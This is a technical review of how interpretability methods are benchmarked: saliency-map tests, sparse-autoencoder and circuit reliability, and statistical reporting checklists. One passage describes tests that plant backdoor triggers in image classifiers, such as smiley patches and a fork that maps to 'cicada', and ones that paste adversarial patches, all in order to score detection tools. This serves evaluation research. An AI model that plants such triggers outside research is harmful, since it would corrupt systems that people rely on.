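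One test of saliency methods used 100 pictures containing patches with known outlines. It applied 16 standard methods to a ResNet50 and a VGG19 and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's outline. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which was included for comparison. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest, including integrated gradients, did not.

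Part of this result may come from the scoring. The correlation weights every pixel of the patch equally, but the network may respond mainly to the smiley's eyes. The patch covers about 8% of a 224 by 224 picture. If only a tenth of the patch matters, a map that marks just that tenth would have a correlation of 0.30 with the outline. A cruder map that marks the whole patch plus an equally large area around it would get 0.67. Occlusion tends to produce cruder maps like this because it slides a square across the picture.

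Gevaert and colleagues used a related test that doesn't modify the network. They pasted an adversarial patch, a small image designed to make an existing network predict the wrong class, into each input and measured how much the map's top-ranked pixels overlapped it. The score is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover, so a map with half its top pixels inside the patch gets 0.33. This metric ranked the methods more consistently from image to image than any other in their study. It shares the backdoor test's weakness of favouring coarse maps, and adversarial patches are also full of sharp contrasts that an edge detector would find.

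### From planted features to ordinary models

A planted feature is usually compact, conspicuous and closely tied to one answer. An ordinary network combines many weak, overlapping cues, such as fur, ears and grass, that no one can outline. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn backdoors especially strongly, so finding one may be much easier than real debugging. Success on a planted feature is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on an ordinary network, particularly if an edge detector also succeeds.

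Failure ought to count for more, because a method that can't find a smiley that controls the output almost every time is unlikely to find a faint cue with little effect. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Their caution is partly justified, because an accurate map can fail on the overlap scores.

Tests with planted features are closest to ordinary practice when the concern is that a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Casper and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by natural objects, such as one meant to make the network classify pictures containing a fork as "cicada". These triggers are more realistic than patches but weaker, working on 31% to 43% of pictures, and the saliency test used only patches. A harder and more informative test would use natural triggers and compare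 each map with one for the same picture from a network without the backdoor. If a method highlights the fork equally in both maps, it is responding to the picture rather than the backdoor.

### Attack-based methods in these tests

None of the six studies that scored many methods (Meta-Rank, Gevaert and colleagues, Stassin and colleagues, and the mosaic, watermark and backdoor tests) includes an attack-based saliency method such as AGI, BIG, MFABA or AttEXplore. Casper and colleagues did test adversarial attacks, but used them to generate pictures of what a trigger might look like. These attacks were among the best tools for helping people identify triggers, though no single tool let people pick the right one of eight options more than half the time. That result doesn't carry over to saliency maps, because they mark parts of an existing picture.

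Computing time explains only part of the gap. AGI would take about two hours to produce maps for all 2,048 images in Gevaert and colleagues' study, and MFABA would take under a minute, based on the ResNet-50 speeds Zhu and colleagues published for ImageNet. A robustness metric that recomputes each map 50 times would raise AGI's total to about 100 hours.

These methods' scores on the tests would also need careful interpretation. In a mosaic of two cats and two sports cars, an AGI search from "tabby" towards "sports car" can succeed by making the cars look more like cars. This lowers the probability of "tabby", so pixels in the car photographs get positive credit. The mosaic test counts that as an error, although it correctly describes what would change the decision. AttEXplore never gives negative credit, so it could be scored only on precision. The watermark test with inverted colours would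 be more revealing, because Local Attribution moves each pixel in proportion to its value and should show the reversal, whereas AGI and AttEXplore don't multiply by the pixel's value and might not.

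## Seeds, settings and simple comparison methods in language-model interpretability

Researchers who study language models have run into many of the same problems, though they work with objects other than saliency maps. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. The main benchmarks use open models with at most 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger models.

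A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that breaks activations into simpler pieces. For an activation vector h, its encoder computes a list of strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, which here means a direction in activation space, not a pixel. The function σ sets most strengths to zero, so typically only dozens of the many thousands of features are active on a token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable idea, such as legal citations. Explained variance is the share of the variation in h that the reconstruction captures.

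A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and of the connections (edges) between them that is supposed to carry out one task. A standard task is to complete "John gave an apple to" with "Mary" after a clause that mentions both people.

### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed for the initial weights. An algorithm paired the features one to one to maximize similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions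 and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Retraining an image classifier changes the model, so a faithful saliency map may have to change too. Here the language model stayed the same, and the difference came entirely from the tool used to explain it.

The overlap fell when the SAE had more features or more active features per token, and rose with longer training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier positive results came from smaller SAEs of an older type, which they also found to be more stable.

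In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on GPT-2, using 16,384 features. They looked for a match to each feature in every other run, again with a threshold of 0.7, but compared only decoder directions. A feature was stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of runs. The next table compares three types of SAE. ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep feature strengths low, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

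| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More training did not remove the problem. The unstable share of the TopK SAE levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

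The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Switching off stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space, even though they did not match individually. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can rebuild any point in the plane from at most two active features, but the closest features of the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match.

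Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a version of the randomisation check for saliency maps. The share of stable features fell sharply. However, an automatic test of whether a written description predicts when a feature is active could still give high scores, so it would not have shown that the model had learned nothing.

### SAEBench and its noise

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven types on eight metrics under one protocol. Which type did best depended on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features from general to specific, did best on five of the eight metrics at ordinary sparsity levels, but reconstructed activations worse than several rivals. ReLU SAEs were the most stable across seeds but scored worse than the other types on five metrics. Karvonen and colleagues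 advise testing each type at several sparsity levels, and they decline to combine the metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

One of SAEBench's developers later audited it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different evaluation seeds. All the variation was therefore noise in the metric. The audit covered these metrics, among others:

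- **Sparse probing** predicts a labelled property, such as a text's language, from a few features. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

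| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the minimum gap at which two single-run scores differ at the 95% level, about 3.9 standard deviations. For TPP, that gap is almost as large as the score itself.

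Training seeds added more noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics, counting different settings separately, clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven only measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR with 10 features turned off, each seed gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner chosen largely by luck.

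Some metrics also gave wrong results when the right answer was known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. With 10 features off, SCR had a rank correlation of +0.65 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 500 off, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 off, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that used the true features. Karvonen and colleagues had singled out SCR because it showed clear differences between types of SAE, but such differences are not evidence of quality if the metric is invalid.

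### Autoencoders with random parts

Dummy methods exposed weaknesses in the metrics for saliency maps, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built similar controls for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start, and trained the rest as usual. On interpretability, the controls scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On RAVEL, which tests whether swapping features can change one fact about a city without changing others, the controls scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

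The control that produced the closest results was only partly random. Training could change its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Within that limit, training can move a direction until it has a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value. The encoder was also free to learn.

Completely freezing the decoder had a larger effect. It cut explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and RAVEL scores from about 0.73 to about 0.6 for another. The frozen and trained versions still had the same sparse probing score, 0.70, at one sparsity level. That test used the five-dataset version of sparse probing, so the 113-dataset version that Chanin recommends might distinguish them better.

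Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore get a high reconstruction score without finding most of the features, just as a saliency map can get a high insertion score without being the right explanation.

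### How much circuits vary

To find a circuit, researchers run the model on an input and on a corrupted version that should change the answer. They replace one part's activation with its value from the corrupted run and measure the change in output. Doing this for every edge takes too long in large models, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two activations. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over steps between the two runs, which is integrated gradients with the corrupted run as the reference input. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges.

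Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how well such circuits repeat on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled the original examples with replacement to make 100 new datasets and found a circuit for each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56, at which two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14.

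Rewording the prompts gave a higher overlap (0.80) than resampling did, and a lower circuit error (0.15 against 0.44). Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Méloux and colleagues take the higher error under resampling as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But the rewording test left out one of the three tasks, subject-verb agreement, where circuit errors were about 0.75 for the Llama model they tabulate. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

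Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. The next table covers a task in which the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. All the circuits come from the instruction-tuned Llama model and the same data. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

| Method | How it combines scores | Replacement activation | Edges | Circuit error | Edges shared with the first circuit | Jaccard index |
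|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 0.19 | – | – |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Sum | Corrupted run | 16 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted run | 23 | 0.20 | 15 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG on activations | Sum | Corrupted run | 17 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.098 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Median | Corrupted run | 10 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.086 |

The index falls both when circuits disagree and when they differ in size. The 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge one, but the two score only 0.571. The 17-edge circuit is a real disagreement, because it shares only four edges with the first circuit and reproduces the model's answers about equally well. Faithfulness alone therefore can't show which of the two is right.

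The other two tasks are weaker evidence. Their circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so they were poor explanations, and their instability doesn't show that good circuits would be unstable.

### The fill value in circuit scores

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which standardises tasks, models and corrupted inputs. Researchers tune their methods on validation data and submit them for scoring on a private test set, so they cannot use the test examples to choose settings.

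Its circuit scores closely resemble the insertion score. The benchmark keeps a growing share k of the edges, from 0.1% to all of them, and replaces the activations on the rest. If m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the corrupted input's answer, the faithfulness of circuit C and its average distance from the full model N are

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk ,$$

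where ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. A CMD of 0 is best. The replacement activations play the role of the fill value, and the benchmark takes them from the corrupted run. EAP also needs replacement activations when it searches for a circuit. The table shows what happened when these changed on the task with Mary and John. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a random edge inside the circuit outranks one outside it.

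| Replacement used by EAP | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Average activation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

On GPT-2, EAP looked almost ten times better when it used the same replacement as the test. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, which integrated gradients also has when its reference input matches the fill value. They argue that a method should use the corrupted input because that input partly defines the task. Their argument is reasonable, but the advantage disappeared where the true circuit was known, though the differences there are small and come from one artificial model.

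*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a contest built on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects were particularly effective ways to find circuits.

### Tests with a measurable outcome

Some language-model benchmarks test predictions that can turn out wrong, which insertion and deletion do not. For example, in another part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a researcher might propose that certain features store the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The test replaces the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the proposal is right, the model should output 32 instead of 42.

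SAE features did no better on these tests than individual neurons, the raw entries of the activation vector. On easy science questions with Gemma-2 2B, changing the SAE features proposed to hold the answer had the predicted effect 70% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for neurons. On addition, the two scored nearly the same.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could detect 500 concepts in text and steer a model into writing about them. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The methods included difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it; LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning; and ReFT-r1, the paper's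 own method.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

The ordinary SAE result relied on automatic labels to match features to concepts. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead closed about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and difference in means, so most of the failure came from the labels. Even then, the SAE barely beat a classifier that counts words and uses none of the model's internals. Integrated gradients did worse than chance, but it is designed to divide credit for one output among the tokens, not to compare texts.

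In the image papers, the older methods may have been undertuned. In the language-model work, defenders of SAEs argued that the AxBench benchmark had underestimated SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four forums for testing. On several forums, SAEs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still scored below prompting.

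The steering strength probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept. The selection of concepts is a more important change. AxBench fixed its concepts first, whereas the new procedure kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag, so it tested SAEs on concepts they represented well. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts, which suggests they were easier. The LoRA score came from the old concepts, so a fair comparison would rerun LoRA on the new ones.

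Measured outcomes also depend on the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that fully matched the intended topic but were scored 0 for topic match by the language model acting as judge. Even a perfect judge would only show which method steers best. Prompting steers better than SAEs without explaining anything about the model's activations, so its lead is a reason not to use SAEs for steering, but it can't show whether their features are the ones the model uses.

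## Reporting checklists and statistical tests for a repeatable comparison

There is no agreed standard for comparing saliency methods. Researchers have proposed checklists of what a study should report, which would let another laboratory repeat a comparison. Statistical tests from the wider field of machine learning help estimate whether a method's lead would hold on new images, seeds or networks.

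### Ten items to report

In July 2026, the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed ten things that any study using saliency maps should state. The list is not a ratified standard. The table gives each item, an answer for AGI based on the 2021 experiments, and a likely failure if a study omits the item.

| What to state | Answer for AGI | Risk if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the output to explain | InceptionV3, probability of the true class | Maps of a raw score and of a probability can differ in sign |
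| What counts as a feature, and any processing for display | Pixels; credits clipped by percentile for display only | Readers compare pixels with regions, or admire the clipping |
| Reference input | End points of attacks towards 20 random wrong classes | Two maps explain different contrasts |
| What replaces a hidden feature | Not applicable, because AGI hides no pixels | Credits depend on unnatural inputs that nobody described |
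| Path or sampling plan | Signed steps of 0.05, at most 20 per class | A coarse sum misses part of the change in output |
| Axioms that hold and fail | Completeness for each single-class map, apart from step error | Readers assume guarantees that the method lacks |
| Approximation error, seeds and spread | Share of the output change that the credits miss; variation over seeds | Nobody can repeat the map |
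| Result of a randomisation check | Change after randomising the network, next to the change from a new seed | A map that ignores the model passes for an explanation |
| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score; largest change in the map when the image changes slightly | The claim rests on how the map looks |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Artefacts of adversarial reference inputs | Readers trust the map too far |

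The number of steps along the path affects the credit that integrated gradients assigns. The survey's example function, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. If a program takes the slope at the end of each step, the credit comes to 0.77 with ten steps and 0.97 with 100.

The survey also sets out how to investigate a disagreement between two methods about the same picture. Researchers should first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. They should then compare the reference inputs and the treatment of missing features, and rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. They should report the disagreement as a real difference between the methods only if these things match.

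Researchers could complete all ten items and still not report enough for others to repeat their comparison. The survey's model answer for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50 gives the blur of the reference input (30 pixels), the number of steps (200) and an insertion score of 0.74. It omits the fill value, the number of images and the number of pixels per step, even though the survey includes a warning that insertion scores depend strongly on the fill. No item covers how researchers chose and tuned the comparison methods.

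Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a similar form for the scores themselves. Anyone who introduces a metric would state its assumptions, its known failures and how a method could score well without being any better. Their sample card for the deletion score lists the fill value as an assumption. Its example of gaming the score is a method that picks pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural.

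The sample card also shows how easily such forms can get the direction of a score wrong. It says this trick gives a "high" score and that redundant features make the score "artificially low". In the version by Petsiuk and colleagues, a low area is better, and the trick lowers the area while redundancy raises it. The template should add a field for whether a higher or lower score is better.

### Training the classifier for steadier rankings

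Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to make the benchmark more consistent. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they ranked saliency methods separately on each image and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed (1 is perfect agreement). They used 12 methods, eight scores computed by masking or revealing parts of an image, and ResNet-50 networks trained on five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, bowel images and embryos. Each test used 100 to 200 images.

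They changed the network's training in three ways, alone and in combination:

- **Masked images:** extra training pictures with parts blacked out, dimmed or blurred, as in the tests.
- **Attacked images:** extra pictures altered by projected gradient descent, with no pixel moving by more than 1/255 of its range.
- **Focal loss:** a loss of −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. With γ = 2, a picture with p = 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, which discourages overconfidence.

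The next table gives the average change in alpha over all datasets and scores. Its other columns give the share of test images needed for the same method to rank first with 95% probability, for three families of methods and for a mixed group of three.

| Training | Change in alpha | Grad-CAM family | Gradient methods | Masking methods | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 47% | 26% | 70% | 81% |
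| Masked images | +0.061 | 33% | 28% | 83% | 81% |
| Attacked images | −0.013 | 56% | 36% | 56% | 79% |
| Focal loss | +0.032 | 52% | 27% | 67% | 84% |
| Masked images and focal loss | +0.067 | 29% | 23% | 76% | 76% |
| All three | +0.083 | 53% | 37% | 64% | 77% |

The gain is modest and varies a lot. With masked images and focal loss, alpha on the car photographs rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. Gomez and Mouchère's claim that their changes reduce the number of images needed for every group of methods holds only if one picks the best training recipe for each group afterwards. Using all three changes together raised alpha most but increased the number of images needed for two of the four groups.

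Their significance test is also invalid. They resampled the images 5,000 times, computed alpha each time, and ran an ordinary two-sample test on the two sets of 5,000 values. Researchers can choose any number of resamples, and a large enough number makes even a trivial difference "significant". With 5,000, a difference of about a twenty-fifth of alpha's standard error would count as significant. A valid test would compute the difference in alpha within each resample and check whether the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero.

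Training with all three changes processes four batches of images per step instead of one, and it cut accuracy on the birds from 76.6% to 70.0%. As with ROAR, the result applies to a retrained network, not to a classifier already in use.

### A paired comparison with numbers

Suppose a new method's mean insertion score is 0.02 higher than an old method's on the same images. A paired comparison subtracts the old score from the new one for each image. If these differences have an average d and a standard deviation s over n images, the 95% interval for the true average difference is approximately

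$$d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With s = 0.2, the number of images decides whether the lead is distinguishable from zero.

| Images | 95% interval | Lowest and highest plausible lead | Chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 ± 0.039 | −0.019 to 0.059 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 ± 0.012 | 0.008 to 0.032 | 89% |

Pairing scores by image matters because some photographs are easy for every method. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, treating the two sets of scores as independent would widen the interval for 1,000 images to ±0.022, enough to include zero.

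AGI-20 led the plain gradient by 0.024 on 1,000 images. By the same formula, the interval for this difference would include zero only if the per-image differences had a standard deviation above 0.39, which would be very large for scores between 0 and 1. The sample of images is therefore a smaller concern than the number of classes or the fill value.

Papers also need to define "±". *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports both the spread between images and an interval for the mean for each method. For integrated gradients on a vision transformer, the mean is 83.1, the spread is 9.7, and the interval runs from 82.1 to 83.9. The spread is about ten times the half-width of the interval.

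A clear average lead can still be small. If the differences in the example are normally distributed, the new method wins on only 54% of images.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a test that takes the size of a lead into account. They call algorithm A better than B if chance can't explain A's lead and A plausibly wins at least 75% of paired runs. In their simulations, comparing single runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Their criterion reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

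Each run here retrains a network with new data splits and seeds, so the 75% doesn't apply directly to single images. Bouthillier and colleagues also say their framework does not cover fixed, ready-made models, where only the test data can vary. Most saliency comparisons use such models, although the saliency methods' own seeds also vary.

### What more seeds and networks add

Running five seeds on 1,000 images gives 5,000 scores, but they are not independent. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval in the example from ±0.012 to ±0.006. Researchers should average each image's scores across seeds first, or resample whole images with all their scores, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does.

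When the interval is calculated correctly, extra seeds narrow it very little. If the total standard deviation is 0.2 and variation between seeds alone has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging five seeds reduces the interval only from ±0.0124 to ±0.0111. Seeds are more useful for measuring how much individual explanations change between runs. In the same 2026 study, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

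Repeated runs help even less if they share something that affects them all, such as one set of tuned settings. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over k runs as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where σ² is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With ρ = 0.5, ten runs reduce the variance to 55% of its original value, and no number of runs can take it below 50%. The remedy is to vary as many things as possible at once. On their five tasks, 100 runs that varied everything except the tuning were worth between 2 and 100 fully independent runs. They took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the tuning was repeated each time. Varying only the network's starting weights, the usual practice, was worth two independent runs at best.

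To show that a method is better in general, it must be tested on several networks, and the number of networks then matters more than the number of images. Suppose the lead on five networks is 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. The average is still 0.02, but the interval is ±0.028, because five networks are too few to estimate the lead on untested networks precisely. With five values, 2.78 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The published leads of AttEXplore++ over Local Attribution on four networks average 0.005, with an interval of ±0.057.

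*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of 11 saliency methods, ran into this limit. Its test could distinguish two methods only if their average ranks differed by at least 5.34 places, almost half the scale. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, so distinguishing methods one place apart would take about 28 times as many networks.

### Correcting for many methods

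A 95% interval for the difference between two equally good methods excludes zero 5% of the time. The AttEXplore++ paper compares twelve methods. If all twelve were equally good and the tests were independent, comparing one with the other eleven would produce at least one false difference 43% of the time, and comparing all 66 pairs would do so 97% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were really equal) by the number of tests. The lead of 0.02 on 1,000 images has a p-value of 0.0016. The correction raises it to 0.017 for 11 tests, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, and to 0.10 for 66 tests, which is above it. Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. It gives the same protection against false positives, misses fewer real differences,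 and doesn't require independent tests.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change published conclusions. Correction raised one p-value in *Does Explainability Transfer?* from 0.011 to 0.055. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), which used Holm's correction, Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of integrated gradients had different average scores, but the difference was not significant. That doesn't prove the methods are equal, but the data don't support a table that ranks one above the other.

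No correction covers settings that researchers tried and left out of the paper. Separate tuning images are the protection against that.

### Conference rules and an objection to them

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. It covers how researchers chose their settings, what variation the error bars capture and how much computing each experiment took. Its guidance on code covers comparison methods as well as the new method. However, releasing code is optional. Researchers may also answer "no" to an item and give a reason, such as that error bars would take too much computing.

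NeurIPS has also added a track for replications in 2026. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits these to replications of work published from 2025 onwards, so a replication of the AGI, MFABA or AttEXplore results would not be eligible.

In *standard error of what now* (2025), Recht objects that nobody has shown the statistical rules improve papers. Recht also points out that the conference tells researchers how to describe their error bars but does not make them release code. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), the only mandate Recht supports is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

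The saliency papers largely support that priority. The code might explain why the plain gradient has two different scores, but error bars would not have. Recht also argues that a test with 15 questions needs no statistics, because anyone can read the answers. That argument doesn't apply to saliency maps, because there is no answer key for checking 1,000 of them.

### A protocol and its costs

The protocol below would fix most of the problems that a comparison can fix. The times are for one method on one network and one graphics card. They assume AGI's speed of about 19 minutes per 1,000 maps, 224 steps each for insertion and deletion, and a classifier that processes 1,000 images a second. Under these assumptions, scoring 1,000 maps with one fill value takes about seven and a half minutes.

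| Requirement | Cost | Case against requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Try the same number of settings, say six, for every method | About 80 minutes with 500 images | Tuning rewards a better score, which may not mean a more faithful map; six trials cover one setting well and five settings badly |
| Tune on 500 images and report results on 1,000 others | No extra computing, but 500 more images | Small medical datasets may not have enough |
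| Include the plain gradient, a random map and an edge detector | Seconds or minutes to make; 7.5 minutes each to score | A dummy can win because the score is bad, and readers may blame the methods |
| Score with four fill values, such as black, average colour, blur and noise | 22 more minutes | Conflicting rankings don't show which is right, and authors can quote the best one |
| Run five seeds for every method with random steps | 76 more minutes to make the maps | The averages will barely move |
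| Publish a score for every image, with paired intervals and Holm's correction | A few megabytes and almost no computing | Formal tests can make a trivial lead look important |
| Release the maps and the code for every method | About 200 megabytes per 1,000 maps, plus staff time | Companies and hospitals may be unable to share code, models or scans |

The total is about five and a half hours if researchers score every seed with every fill. Ten methods on five networks would take about 11 days on one card. Most saliency methods are much faster than AGI, and scoring the extra seeds with only one fill would save another three days. A small laboratory could reasonably use fewer networks and limit its claims to those.

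*Playing the network backward* (2026) already does some of this. It reports selected settings for both its own method and the competing methods on a 565-image test set, gives intervals and running times, and marks every result that is not significantly different from the best.

If a journal could require only one item, the score for every image and the code that produced it would be a good choice. These take little effort to share, and other researchers could use them to run tests that the original paper left out. They would probably also have exposed the apparent sorting mistake in the average ranks published by Wickstrøm and colleagues. But they cover only the settings that someone ran, so they can't replace equal tuning.
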